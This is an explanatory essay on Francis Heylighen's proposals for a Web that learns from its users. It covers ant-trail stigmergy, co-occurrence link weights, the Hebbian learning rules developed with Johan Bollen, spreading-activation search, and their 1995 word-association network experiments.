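# Francis Heylighen's algorithms for a Web that learns from its users

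## What is a collective mental map, and why would a group need one?

Francis Heylighen is a Belgian researcher at the Free University of Brussels who works in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in systems. His 1999 paper *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web* is about how large groups might solve problems that their members cannot solve alone, and how the World-Wide Web could help them do it. The paper was part of a larger project in which Heylighen, a few colleagues in Brussels and a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico looked for ways to make the Web adapt to its users. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *PCP Research on Intelligent Webs*, a 1999 summary of that work, he described such a Web as a first step towards a "global brain". He later explained in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2012) that the phrase is a metaphor for the network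 that people form together with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links, with nobody in control of the whole. Earlier advocates of the idea included the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the physicist Peter Russell. Heylighen objected in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* that none of them had made clear how such a network would learn, think or solve problems. His paper on collective intelligence is an attempt to supply those details.

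Heylighen defines a problem as a difference between the situation an agent perceives and the situation it wants. The goal can be vague, as long as the agent can tell better situations from worse ones. Solving the problem means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the first situation to the second. One system is more intelligent than another if it solves more problems in the same time, or finds better solutions to the same problems. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to find more or better solutions than its members would find working individually. Heylighen compares the group with everything its members would have come up with separately, so a committee that only picks its cleverest member's idea does not qualify.

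Groups differ a lot in how far they outperform their individual members. A single ant or termite has very little ability, yet colonies cope with complicated surroundings. Markets balance supply and demand on a scale no planner could manage, and in simulations from 1993 they reached equilibrium quickly even when the traders had no intelligence at all. Heylighen wants to know whether clever individuals can make a very clever group. Ordinary committees are a discouraging example, because the plan that several competent people produce together is rarely much better than what one of them would have written alone.

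He lists several reasons, drawn from common experience of meetings rather than from experiments. Members have limited understanding and memory. An expert may be unable to follow a proposal from another field, or may misread it because the two people use the same word differently, and nobody remembers everything that came up. People also compete for status and dismiss opinions that differ from their own. A pecking order forms, and good suggestions from low-ranking members are ignored. Speech makes this worse, because only one person can talk at a time. Splitting the meeting into subgroups lets several conversations run at once, but the subgroups then have to keep each other informed, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Five subgroups make ten pairs, and ten make 45. Meeting software of the 1990s eased some of these problems (anonymous contributions, for instance, take away the advantage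 of rank), but its designers intended it for small groups, not millions of people.

### The mental map as a graph

An intelligent agent does much of its trial and error in its head, and its success depends on how it represents the problem. Heylighen calls this representation a mental map and writes it as M = {N, L, P}. N is a set of nodes, which represent possible states of the problem. L is a set of links between nodes, which represent actions that turn one state into another. P is the preference function, which gives every link a weight between 0 and 1. Links have a direction because some actions, such as breaking an egg, can't be undone. The map is therefore a weighted, directed graph, and a solution is a chain of links from the initial state to a goal state.

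Take a visitor walking from a station to a museum, with a map of five places. From the station, links lead to the market (weight 0.8) and to the bridge (0.5). A link leads from the market to the harbour (0.6), and another from the bridge to the museum (0.7). The harbour is a dead end. Suppose also that the visitor can see only the links that leave the present place. Heylighen's basic search procedure is to follow the strongest link not yet tried and, when there is none, to go back to an earlier place that still has one:

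1. At the station, take the 0.8 link to the market.
2. At the market, take the only link, to the harbour.
3. The harbour has no onward links, so go back to the market. That has no untried link either, so go back to the station.
4. Take the remaining link to the bridge, and from there the link to the museum.

The procedure works, but only after a wasted trip to the harbour. With a weight of 0.9 on the link from station to bridge, two moves would have been enough. Besides better weights, the map can be improved with new links, such as a direct one from the market to the museum. Heylighen argues that the two improvements have to go together, because each new link is another option to try, and a bigger map with poor weights can slow the search.

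If every member of a group has the same mental map, they all find the same solutions, and working together can only make them faster. If their maps differ, members can fill each other's gaps, but a partial solution only makes sense on the map it came from, so they would have to exchange maps as well. A person's map amounts to everything they have learned in their lifetime, and nobody has the spare capacity to absorb dozens of these. Even if someone did, there would be no obvious way to resolve the contradictions between them. Heylighen therefore turns to animals that coordinate without exchanging maps.

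### Termite mounds and ant trails

In 1959 the French entomologist Pierre Grassé described how termites build. At first they drop mud more or less at random. Then they add mud to the existing heaps, favouring the bigger ones, which grow into columns that lean towards each other and join as arches. No termite directs the work or needs to remember it. Grassé named the mechanism stigmergy, from the Greek for "mark" and "work". A trace that one animal leaves in the environment prompts others to act. The trace stays in place for anyone who comes along, unlike a spoken message, which is lost if its addressee misses it.

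Biologists have since revised the idea that mud attracts mud. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, gave termites a disk of damp clay with ready-made pillars or a small wall on it. The termites dropped their pellets mostly where the surface curved sharply and along the edges of the disk, and evaporation was strong in both places. This is still stigmergy, since the shape of the structure guides the next builder, but the cue seems to be moisture leaving the surface rather than the presence of a heap.

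Ant trails are the more important case for Heylighen's argument. An ant returning from food leaves a chemical called a pheromone along its path, and other ants tend to follow the stronger scent. If they find food too, they add to the trail; if the food has run out, the trail evaporates. Suppose two paths lead to the same food, and a round trip takes ten minutes by path A and eight by path B. At first the ants choose evenly. But in 40 minutes an ant on A comes home four times and an ant on B five times, so B collects five deposits for every four on A. The next ants are slightly more likely to choose B, and their deposits strengthen its scent further. This is positive feedback, in which an increase makes further increase more likely. Eventually nearly all the ants use B, although no ant has compared the two paths.

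Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) showed that a large majority of foragers in real colonies of *Lasius niger*, the common black garden ant, take the shorter path. They also found that U-turns, where ants turn back partway along a path, contributed much more to this result than the laying of trails in both directions, so quicker round trips only partly explain it. Some ants also depend on the trail less than Heylighen supposes when he writes that they need not remember where the food is. According to the review *Regulation of Ant Foraging*, *Lasius niger* foragers follow their own memory when it conflicts with social information, while Argentine ants follow the social information. His argument still holds, because the trails can be a shared memory without being the ants' only memory.

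Heylighen uses the term "collective mental map" for a memory outside anyone's head that all members of a group can read and change, and that records problem states, possible actions and preferences among those actions. The ants' trail network is such a map, while the termite mound is not. Termites that add mud are directly building the mound, whereas ants that lay pheromone carry no extra food by doing so but leave guidance for later trips. Each patch of trail marks a place (a state) and a way to the next place (an action), and its concentration of scent indicates a preference for that action over others.

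A complete record of a discussion meets only the first half of that definition. Everyone can read it and add to it, but it gets longer as more people take part, which makes it harder to extract any advice. An editor could shorten it but would have to understand all of it, so the record could never usefully outgrow one person's understanding. Pheromone trails need no editor because the ones that lead nowhere fade. Books have a different weakness. Libraries let many people read them, but few people get to write them, and a reader who wants to correct one usually has to write another.

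### Three ways to build the map

The simplest way to combine many people's preferences is to average them. If n people each give link *l* a weight, the collective weight is

$$P_{col}(l)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i(l)$$

If one person gives options A, B and C the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the collective weights are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25, and B ranks first.

Norman Johnson of Los Alamos tested this on a simulated maze. The version in Johnson, Rasmussen and colleagues' *Symbiotic Intelligence* (1998) had 35 nodes and 14 shortest routes of nine steps each. Each simulated individual first wandered with no overall view of the maze until it found the exit, which took 34.3 steps on average. At every node, the individual gave the highest weight to the last link it had used there. Following these links cuts out the loops, because the last time an individual left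 a node, it went on to the exit without returning. On a second run, using these weights, the average fell to 12.8 steps. Johnson then averaged the weights of many individuals who had never communicated and ran the maze with the result. With more than 20 contributors, the route took 9 to 11 steps. *The Symbiotic Intelligence Project* (Johnson and Rasmussen, 1998) reports that groups of more than five did better than their average member.

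That is a saving of roughly 14 to 30 percent over the average individual. Heylighen acknowledges that this is modest, since one would seldom employ a hundred people to do slightly better than one. He adds that a large enough collective beat even the best individual. In this maze, that could happen only if no individual had found a nine-step route, the shortest possible. Johnson and colleagues' figures compare the group with its average member, which is an easier test than the one in Heylighen's own definition.

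Heylighen explains that averaging helps because each individual leans towards the right choice but also makes random errors, which cancel out. If the errors are independent and have a typical size σ, the error of the average is about σ/√n. Halving it takes four times as many people, which is why the returns diminish so fast. The errors must also have no common bias. If everyone overrates the same link by 0.2, the average overrates it by 0.2 too, however large the group is.

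Johnson (1999), in *Self-Organizing Knowledge Systems*, reported that groups of individuals who moved at random gained nothing from pooling. The error-cancelling explanation predicts this, since there was no shared tendency towards the right choice to bring out. But Johnson also found that letting only the better performers contribute made the collective route worse, which cancelling errors would not obviously produce. Johnson concludes that diversity matters in its own right, perhaps because poor performers have been to parts of the maze that the others missed.

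Averaging is also wasteful, because every individual has to explore the whole maze first. Ants avoid this through positive feedback. One ant that finds a large food source can start a trail, others strengthen it, and the colony ends up with a map of surroundings that no single ant has covered. The danger is that a reasonably good option attracts everybody before anyone has found a better one. How serious this is depends on how strictly individuals follow the strongest trail. A common way to write it gives trail *i*, with strength *w*ᵢ, the probability

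$$p_i=\frac{w_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k w_k^{\alpha}}$$

where α is the sensitivity to the trail. If one trail is twice as strong as its only rival, α = 1 sends two thirds of the ants down it and α = 3 sends eight ninths. A high α exploits what the colony knows, and a low α leaves more ants to explore. Heylighen cites a 1996 search algorithm modelled on ants, by Marco Dorigo and colleagues, which did best at α = 1. In Johnson's maze, on the other hand, choosing links by probability instead of always taking the strongest was a disaster. The likely reason is that Johnson's individuals had finished learning by then. A detour cost them steps and added nothing to the map, whereas an ant's detour can start a new trail.

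Among live ants, an early lead can easily become permanent. *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* (Grüter, Schürch and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments in which *Lasius niger* colonies chose between two identical feeders. When both had plenty of feeding holes, most ants ended up at one feeder, which in 11 of 12 trials was the one that had been ahead after five minutes. When each had a single hole, crowding spread the ants evenly. Crowding also let colonies move to a better feeder that appeared 15 minutes late. Crowding doesn't limit a web page's popularity in this way, since any number of people can read the page at once.

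Heylighen suggests that discussion is the human counterpart of this feedback. In a procedure called Policy Delphi, participants propose actions, rate each other's anonymous proposals on a five-point scale and give reasons. They then see the spread of ratings and the arguments, and rate again, until opinions settle. The arguments can also give participants ideas for options nobody had listed, which pheromone cannot do.

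The third mechanism is division of labour. People who succeed at one kind of problem get more problems of that kind and become better at them, so specialists emerge, each with a detailed map of a small area. The collective map includes every node and link that any of them has. For the weights, Heylighen offers the same average as before, counting a zero for everyone who does not know the link. If only one person in a hundred knows a link and rates it 0.9, its collective weight is 0.009. This does no harm at a node where all the links are specialists' links, because they shrink alike and keep their order. But where a node also has links that everybody knows, the specialists' links count for almost nothing beside them. Heylighen allows weights to develop through feedback instead, which would avoid the zeros.

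Specialists' maps must also overlap. If the chemist's map and the biologist's map have no node in common, the collective map splits into two parts, and a search that starts in one can't reach the other. A molecular biologist, who knows some of both fields, connects them. Having more people like this helps ideas spread, although passing an idea through a long chain of them is slow and distorts it. A generalist manager could connect the specialists instead, but then the exchange would be limited by how much the manager can take in, which is the same problem a committee has.

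### What the Web had, and what it lacked

By 1999 the Web already had much of what a collective mental map needs. Its storage was practically unlimited, and anyone with a connection could read a page moments after its author saved it on a server. Its pages and hyperlinks formed a huge directed graph, so it had N and L. People shared access to it, though unequally, since they could publish their own pages and link to anyone else's but could not add links to other people's pages.

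The Web had no explicit measure of preference, P. A page might offer 20 links with nothing to show which ones earlier readers had found worth following. Search engines were only a partial remedy, in Heylighen's view, because they returned hundreds or thousands of hits and users had to guess the words a good answer would contain. Some preference was implicit in the links, since good pages attract more of them, and two new methods, PageRank and HITS, were already using this to rank pages. But the links reflected authors' choices and did not change with use. As *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996) had pointed out, the Web could learn only through people who added links by hand. No individual could grasp more than a small part of it. Readers, meanwhile, expressed a preference each time they clicked on one link rather than another, and Heylighen proposed to turn those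 clicks into weights.

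## How can users' choices create and strengthen links between web pages?

PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998, and HITS, which Jon Kleinberg published the same year, both score web pages using the links between them. In PageRank, a page scores highly if many high-scoring pages link to it. Because each score depends on others, a computer starts with a guess and recalculates until the scores barely change. HITS gives each page two scores, one as an "authority" that good lists of links point to, and one as a "hub" that points to good authorities. Heylighen accepted that both methods seemed to give much better search results, but he objected that they were static, because a link counted for just as much no matter how many readers ignored it. He suggested learning from readers instead, by looking at which pages the same person reads and the order in which people click.

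### From similar people to related pages

The first idea builds on collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a person on the basis of the recorded preferences of many people. It has four steps:

1. Record the preferences of a large group.
2. Find the people whose preferences resemble those of the person who wants advice.
3. Average the preferences of that subgroup, perhaps giving the closest matches more weight.
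4. Recommend the items with the highest averages among those the person hasn't yet rated.

The usual measure of resemblance in the 1990s was the correlation between two people's ratings. Suppose Anna rates three films 5, 3 and 1, and Ben rates them 4, 3 and 2. Both average 3, so Anna's ratings deviate from her average by 2, 0 and −2, and Ben's deviate from his by 1, 0 and −1. The correlation is

$$r=\frac{2\cdot 1+0\cdot 0+(-2)(-1)}{\sqrt{(4+0+4)(1+0+1)}}=\frac{4}{4}=1$$

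Ben is less emphatic than Anna but ranks the films in the same order, so his opinion of a fourth film should be a good guide for her. Someone who rated the three films 1, 3 and 5 would have a correlation of −1 with Anna.

Heylighen saw this as a form of division of labour, since each person's advice goes to people with similar interests. The main difficulty was getting started, because a reliable system needed thousands of people to rate dozens of items each, and the first of them would get nothing in return. A website can avoid this by recording what people do anyway, with a 1 for every page a user has opened and a 0 for every other page. The 0s are harder to interpret than the 1s. Daniëls, De Pauw and Goethals (2026) point out in *Theoretically Sound Item Similarity Measures for Recommender Systems* that a missing click doesn't mean the user disliked the item.

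A collective mental map needs weights on links between pages, however, and collaborative filtering compares people. Heylighen therefore used the same records to compare pages. If many users have read both x and y, the two pages are probably related. He set the weight of the link from y to x equal to the probability that a user has read x, given that the user has read y:

$$P(x|y)=\frac{\#(x\text{ and }y)}{\#(y)}$$

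where # stands for the number of users. Say that 40 users have read y, 200 have read x, and 30 have read both. The link from y to x gets a weight of 30/40 = 0.75, and the link from x to y gets 30/200 = 0.15. Most readers of y also read x, while few readers of x bother with y.

The formula works for any co-occurrence, meaning that two items appear in the same selection. A page that lists links is also a selection, made by its author. In 1999 anyone could apply the formula to such pages by using the search engine AltaVista to count the pages that linked to y and the pages that linked to both x and y, then dividing the second number by the first. The system can also make personal recommendations by adding up the weights of the links to a candidate page from everything the person has read. If someone has read y and z, and the links from them to x have weights of 0.75 and 0.20 respectively, x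 scores 0.95.

Heylighen considered it an advantage that the weights differ by direction. A link from a popular page to an obscure one is weaker than the link back, and he compared this with "inverse user frequency", a correction that reduces the influence of popular items and that had improved recommendations in tests by John Breese and colleagues. The comparison is only partly right, because dividing by #(y) corrects for the popularity of the page the reader has come from, but not for the popularity of the page the system recommends. Every link from y has the same denominator, 40, so the formula ranks candidates by the number of readers they share with y. If every user of the site has opened its home page, then all 40 readers of y have opened it, and the link from y to the home page gets the maximum weight of 1. The home page then ranks above x, even though readers of y are no more likely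 than other users to have opened it.

One way to correct for this is a measure called lift, which divides by the popularity of both pages:

$$\text{lift}(x,y)=\frac{P(x\text{ and }y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

A lift of 1 means that two pages share as many readers as expected by chance. The home page has a lift of 1 with y, and x has a lift of 0.03/(0.2 × 0.04) = 3.75, so x now comes first. But lift is the same in both directions, and it overrates rarely read pages. A page with a single reader, who also read y, has a lift of 25 with y.

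In *Mining Associative Meanings from the Web* (2001), Heylighen applied his formula to words in documents, using counts from Google, and found a strength of 0.066 from "penguin" to "ice" but only 0.010 from "ice" to "penguin". The logarithm of lift, a common alternative, would have given one number for both, and this loss of direction mattered to him. He also acknowledged that common words such as "person" and "time" co-occur with so many others that they seem strongly associated with all of them. He suggested counting two words as a pair only if they appear within about ten words of each other. This removes many accidental pairs, but the formula still divides by the number of windows that contain the first word. "The" would still get a high weight, since it would appear in most of the windows that contain "penguin".

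Lift and Heylighen's formula share a further problem. Two unrelated web pages can look related because the same very active readers open both. Favier, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Do Similarity Measures Measure Similarity?*, imagine a service with 100 equally popular films. Half the customers watch any given film with a probability of 0.01 and the other half with a probability of 0.20, and everyone chooses each film independently. Any two films then share about 1.82 times as many viewers as chance would predict, because a person who has watched one film is probably a heavy viewer.

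Daniëls and colleagues list conditional probability, the measure Heylighen chose, among the typical choices in 2026 and describe it as a heuristic without a proper theoretical justification. Heylighen, by contrast, thought his reasons for the formula were purely theoretical and that it still needed testing on real data.

### Learning from the order of clicks

Co-occurrence doesn't reflect the order in which people read pages. Heylighen also wanted weights that would change while people browsed, as an ant trail changes while ants walk on it. Strengthening a link slightly each time a reader follows it would do this, but it wouldn't create new links. An ant can wander off the trail and start a new one, whereas a reader has to choose from the links on the page. Adding a few random links to each page wouldn't help much, because the Web has hundreds of millions of pages and hardly any of those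 links would be relevant.

Heylighen and his collaborator Johan Bollen found a way to get new links from the paths people were already taking. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, proposed three learning rules. They took the idea from a theory of learning in the brain, known as Hebb's rule, in which the connection between two neurons gets stronger when they are active in close succession. When a reader goes from page A to B and then to C, the rules add these bonuses:

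| Rule | Links strengthened | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A→B and B→C | 1 each |
| Transitivity | A→C | 0.5 |
| Symmetry | B→A and C→B | 0.3 each |

The system keeps a weight for every possible link but shows readers only the strongest ones on each page (ten in the experiments). The link A→C may start out hidden. If enough readers go from A to C through B, the half-points they add move A→C into the visible list. Readers can then click on it directly, and each click adds a full point. When a reader follows A→C and then goes on to D, A→D gains half a point. A single link can eventually replace a long route if enough readers follow that route.

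The bonuses for transitivity and symmetry are smaller because a click is better evidence than a guess based on one. In 1996 Bollen and Heylighen called the exact values "largely arbitrary", though *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models* gives some reasons for them. The 0.5 for transitivity reflected how often they expected a transitive link to be spurious, and the 0.3 for symmetry reflected how relevant they thought reverse links were by comparison. *Dynamic Linking of Smart Digital Objects Based on User Navigation Patterns* describes a later system that used the same rules but swapped the two values, and it justifies them by experience with earlier systems.

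In Bollen and Heylighen's example of a spurious link, a reader goes from "cat" to "milk" and then to "cheese", which strengthens the link from "cat" to "cheese". They expected readers to correct such mistakes by not clicking on the new link, which would then stay at its small initial weight. But the link stays weak only if few readers take this route, because each one who does adds another half-point. After ten readers, the link has 5 points even if nobody has clicked on it, as many as a link that five people chose.

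Symmetry and transitivity together can create links that neither can create alone. Suppose a page about tides and a page about eclipses both link to a page about the Moon, with no other links among the three.

1. Ten readers go from the eclipses page to the Moon page. Symmetry gives the reverse link, from the Moon to eclipses, 10 × 0.3 = 3 points. Say that this is enough to make it visible.
2. A reader goes from the tides page to the Moon page, sees the new link and follows it to eclipses. Transitivity gives half a point to the link from tides to eclipses.
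3. After enough readers have done the same, that link appears on the tides page.

Transitivity could not have started this process, because both original links lead to the Moon page and none leads out of it. Symmetry alone could only have added links in the opposite direction to the two original ones. Together, the rules have connected two pages because both linked to the Moon page, even though their authors may never have heard of each other.

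### Letting old links fade

If weights only grow, a once-popular link can stay at the top of the list long after readers have lost interest in it. Ant trails avoid this problem because the pheromone evaporates. Heylighen proposed to get a similar effect by rescaling the weights after each click so that their total stays the same.

Suppose the weights of all the links on a page add up to 1. A reader follows one link, and the system adds 0.1 to its weight. The total is now 1.1, so the system divides every weight by 1.1. A link that nobody uses for *n* rounds goes from its original weight *w*₀ to

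$$w_n=\frac{w_0}{1.1^{\,n}}$$

After ten rounds it has about 39% of its original weight. If it started at 0.20, it is now at 0.077.

The division shrinks all the weights in proportion, which preserves the order of the links but keeps new clicks from becoming negligible beside old ones. Without it, a new link needs 100 clicks to catch up with one that has collected 100. With it, eight clicks in a row put a new link that starts with a weight of 0 ahead of an old link that starts with a weight of 1, at 0.53 to 0.47. The drawback is that old clicks lose their influence quickly, so eight careless readers can change the order as easily as eight careful ones. An increment smaller than 0.1 would make old clicks count for longer.

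Unlike pheromone, which evaporates whether or not any ants come by, a link on a web page loses weight only when readers follow other links on that page. If nobody visits the page, its weights stay as they are, however outdated. In their experiments of the 1990s, Bollen and Heylighen added the bonuses to the existing weights without renormalising, so each bonus made less difference as the totals grew.

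### Rewarding interest instead of clicks

People click on a link before they know what is behind it. Under the original rules, a link to a page with an enticing title and nothing useful in it gains a full point from every disappointed visitor, and the stronger link attracts more of them. In 1996, Bollen and Heylighen saw that the Web would need some "quality control". They suggested giving the link its bonus only if the reader stayed for a while or followed a further link, rather than immediately going back.

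Heylighen developed this in 2001 into a reward proportional to the reader's interest in both pages, which the system could estimate from reading time. Visits of up to about five seconds count as zero. After that, the estimate rises almost linearly with reading time, then levels off after a few minutes because a reader who leaves a page open for an hour may have stepped away. He cited research showing that people do not spend longer on long irrelevant documents than on short irrelevant ones, so reading time indicates interest rather than length. Experiments would be needed to determine the exact curve. A page that answers a question at a glance would receive no reward, an obvious drawback for a system meant to help people solve problems.

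Another fault was that the transitivity rule rewarded only links between pages two clicks apart. If a reader goes from A to B, C and D, the original rules give A→D nothing, although the pages may well be related. Heylighen first proposed halving the reward with each extra step, so that A→B gets 1, A→C a half and A→D a quarter. A path of ten clicks through eleven different pages contains 55 pairs of an earlier and a later page (Heylighen puts the number at 53), and every pair would now be rewarded. The frequency and transitivity rules together reward only 19. This matters most in large networks, where two related pages may start out many clicks apart.

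Counting steps has a weakness of its own, because one step can take ten seconds or two hours. Someone who reads a page in the morning and another in the afternoon has probably moved on to a different subject. Heylighen therefore replaced the number of steps with the time between visits. He describes the rule in words, but it amounts to

$$\Delta w(A\to B)\propto a_A\,a_B\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where *a* is the reader's interest in each page, *t* is the time between the visits, and λ sets how quickly the reward decays. Take interests of 0.8 and 0.5 and a decay that halves the reward every ten minutes. If the reader opens B two minutes after A, the reward is 0.4 × 0.87 = 0.35. After two hours it is 0.0001, which is practically nothing. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* calls this product of interest and closeness in time "co-activation", and adds that it would bring the lessons of collaborative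 filtering into the learning rules.

A single website could apply all this to its server log, which records who opened which page and when. Doing it across the Web was harder. When a reader goes from page A to B and then to C, the server that holds C receives the address of B, so it can strengthen the reverse link from C to B, but it doesn't receive the address of A. Bollen and Heylighen concluded that transitivity would require changing HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to communicate, so that requests also carried A's address. The server with page C would then have to notify the server with page A. Links on web pages were also embedded in the text, where a server couldn't easily add new ones, so Bollen and Heylighen suggested listing the learned links separately at the bottom of the page.

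### Searching with the weights

Heylighen thought the two methods should work together, with co-occurrence supplying the first weights and the learning rules adjusting them afterward. A reader could use the result as a ranked list of suggestions on each page. He and Bollen also envisioned a more ambitious use, a software agent that would search the weighted Web for the reader.

The agent would use spreading activation, a search method that starts from a few relevant items and passes relevance along weighted links to others. Heylighen defines the relevance R of a document *d*ⱼ as

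$$R(d_j)=K(d_j)\sum_i P(l_{ij})\,R(d_i)$$

Here K is how well the document matches the reader's keywords, and P(*l*ᵢⱼ) is the weight of the link that leads to it from document *d*ᵢ. Suppose a keyword search has produced two starting pages, with relevances of 1.0 and 0.6. Both link to a third page, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and this page matches the keywords only partly, with K = 0.5. Its relevance is

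$$0.5\times(0.5\times 1.0+0.4\times 0.6)=0.5\times 0.74=0.37$$

A fourth page matches the keywords much better, with K = 0.9, but its only incoming link has a weight of 0.1 and comes from the weaker starting page. Its relevance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.054. The agent ranks the third page far higher because of the links readers have strengthened.

Suppose that the third page contains none of the keywords. K is then 0, and so is the product, no matter how strong the links are. The page also passes on no relevance, so the agent can't reach other pages through it. Heylighen chose this deliberately, because a document matching none of the keywords is most probably irrelevant. Yet earlier in the same paper he objects to search engines partly because the best document may use different words from the reader's. His remedy is to calculate K by a method that compares meanings, such as Latent Semantic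 Indexing. This technique compresses a large table of which words occur in which documents, so that documents on the same subject come out close together even if their vocabulary differs. K would still depend entirely on the page's text, but if this method gave the third page a K of 0.3, the page would have a relevance of 0.22 and would be back in the search.

Heylighen's 2001 version for web browsing leaves out the keywords. The search starts from the pages a person has recently read. Each page's activation depends on how interesting the person found it and how long ago they read it. Activation then spreads through the links alone, and the system recommends the unread pages that receive the most activation. He and Bollen had already tried spreading activation through links alone on their experimental network of 150 common nouns, where activating "control" and "society" together led to "government".

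One step of this process is the same calculation that collaborative filtering uses for personal recommendations, and Heylighen saw the extra steps as an improvement. Suppose someone's only recorded preference is a painting by Monet. One step leads to a Renoir that other admirers of the Monet liked, say with a weight of 0.4. A single step can't reach a certain Pissarro, because nobody has liked both it and the Monet. But if the link from the Renoir to the Pissarro has a weight of 0.5, a second step gives the Pissarro an activation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the system can recommend it.

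Each extra step also brings in many more pages, and on the whole Web the calculation would soon become unmanageable. Heylighen suggested confining it to one website, or to the results of a keyword search and their immediate neighbours. Alternatively, the agent could keep a list of pages in order of activation. It would take the most active page it had not yet explored, pass activation along that page's links to other pages, add it to their scores on the list, and repeat until the top scores stopped rising. This takes less computation because the agent explores each page only once, but activation that reaches a page after it has been explored raises that page's score without being passed on.

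## Did the experiments work, and do popular links crowd out better ones?

Bollen and Heylighen (1994) hoped to test their learning rules first on a network of nouns, then on a network of texts, and finally on their own website, Principia Cybernetica Web. They also wanted to see how well the noun network supported browsing and searching once it had organised itself. They ran the noun network twice in 1995, for about a month each time.

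The experimental network's nodes were the 150 most frequent nouns in the LOB corpus, a collection of British English texts. Choosing words by frequency kept the experimenters' preferences out of the selection, and most people understand common words similarly. But people could link "cat" to "mouse" only if both words were common enough to be on the list.

Each of the 22,350 possible links started with a random weight below 0.1. Each volunteer started at a random word and saw the ten words with the strongest links from it, in order of weight. They clicked on the word they associated most closely with the current one, then saw the list for the word they had chosen. If none of the ten seemed suitable, they could ask for ten more, and about one person in four did. Bollen adds in *Adaptive Hypertext Networks That Learn The Common Semantics Of Their Users* that the volunteers did not know what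 determined the order. The first run used the frequency and transitivity rules, and the second added symmetry.

An estimated 600 people took part in each run. The server received about 12,000 requests in total, and samples from its logs suggested that people made about ten selections per visit, which makes 1,200 people if nobody came back. But Bollen and Heylighen report 4,600 requests for the first run, which would mean only about 460 people by the same reasoning.

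### What the networks learned

The list for the word "mind" in the second run changed as follows:

| Position | At the start | After 600 selections | After 4,200 selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | table | thought | thought |
| 2 | order | idea | idea |
| 3 | figure | research | knowledge |
| 4 | party | problem | view |
| 5 | question | need | education |
| 6 | school | light | theory |
| 7 | act | development | development |
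| 8 | history | change | research |
| 9 | fact | view | change |
| 10 | wife | law | problem |

Six hundred selections across the whole network average only four per word. That was enough because the starting weights were so small that even a single symmetry bonus of 0.3 put a link ahead of every link that had never received one.

In the middle column, "light" and "law" must have received a bonus to overtake "table", because neither word was in the original top ten and weights never went down in these experiments. Bollen and Heylighen therefore can't be quite right to describe them as remnants of the random starting order. Perhaps someone chose these words when the list offered nothing better.

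After 2,500 selections, about one for every nine possible links, most words in both networks had links to related words. The networks changed fastest during the first 1,800 selections, then much more slowly. The slowdown doesn't prove that the lists had reached their best order, because the system never rescaled the weights. One click raised a link with 2 points by half, but a link with 40 points by only 2.5%. Bollen and Heylighen give this as one of two reasons for the slowdown. The other is positive feedback, which made the early changes fast. People tended to pick words near the top of the list, and each pick helped keep those words there.

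A cluster analysis, which looks for groups of closely connected nodes, found nine groups in the second network. Bollen and Heylighen gave them names such as "Time" (including age, century, day and evening) and "Control" (including authority, control, power and influence). The largest was "Cognition", with 29 words, including "knowledge", "idea" and "theory". They thought nearly all the words were in the right group, with rare exceptions such as "side" in "Cognition". "Figure" and "kind", which are in "Intimacy" with "love" and "family", also look out of place. The nine groups contain 83 of the 150 words, leaving 67 in no group. Still, the groups formed through rules that only changed individual links, without any information that "evening" and "century" both have to do with time.

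The indirect rules contributed useful links. Of the 20 strongest links in the second network, at least six, including the one from "knowledge" to "research", had received bonuses from transitivity or symmetry before anyone clicked them. The number may be higher, because the system saved its weights only once every 200 selections. If an indirect bonus and a click both fell between two saves, Bollen and Heylighen couldn't tell which came first.

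The two networks' clusters overlapped by 76%. The correlation between their link weights was lower, at 0.58 after 4,200 selections, so the weights in one network account for about a third of the variation in the other (0.58² = 0.34). The runs had different participants, starting weights and rules, and the experiments can't separate their effects. The missing symmetry rule probably explains little of the difference, since adding reverse links to the first network afterwards raised the correlation only to 0.63. Bollen and Heylighen acknowledged that two runs were too few to show that the process reliably produces the same network.

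Their accounts of how much symmetry helped also differ. In 2001, Heylighen wrote that the run with symmetry took about half the time to reach a result of similar quality. In 1998, he and Bollen had reported only that it developed slightly faster at first and levelled off sooner. The later claim may come from their 1996 observation that symmetry practically doubled the number of new links in the early stage, which is not the same as halving the time. With only one run of each kind, even the smaller difference could be due to the participants or the starting weights.

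### Did the networks match people's associations?

Two networks can resemble each other without reflecting how people think. Bollen admitted that he and Heylighen were not yet sure whether their networks represented anything "real". One possible check was to compare them with word association norms, which psychologists compile by saying a word to many people and recording the first word each thinks of. People can answer with any word in the language, but the network had only 150, so the two sets of data overlapped in only a few cases. Heylighen found positive correlations in those cases but did not consider this a reliable validation.

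Bollen and Heylighen therefore replaced the volunteers with a program whose associations they knew exactly. The program had a table of how strongly each word was associated with every other word. It received a goal word and moved towards it by always choosing the link that the table associated most strongly with the goal. If the table associated "theory" more strongly with "idea" than with "bed" or "road", a program looking for "theory" would choose "idea" from a list of those three. The program trained 20 networks from scratch, with 3,000 selections each. On average, the networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with the table.

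Bollen and Heylighen had no other data, so they made the table by averaging the two networks from 1995. They conceded that this seems circular, but argued that any well-structured table would have done, because they only wanted to know whether the rules could recover it. This is a fair defence of the narrow result, since the 20 networks started out random and could only have come to resemble the table through the program's choices. But the rules had already shaped the table, so it may contain the kind of structure that they reproduce easily. Associations collected in some other way might be harder to recover. The simulation also can't show that the table matched anyone's real associations, or that the rules would work as well for hundreds of people who disagree with each other.

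The networks must also have had some errors in common. The correlation between two networks was 0.79, but it should have been about 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67 if each network had differed from the table only by chance. A plausible cause is that links on busy routes collect more bonuses than their place in the table warrants. Averaging the results of more simulations would not remove such errors.

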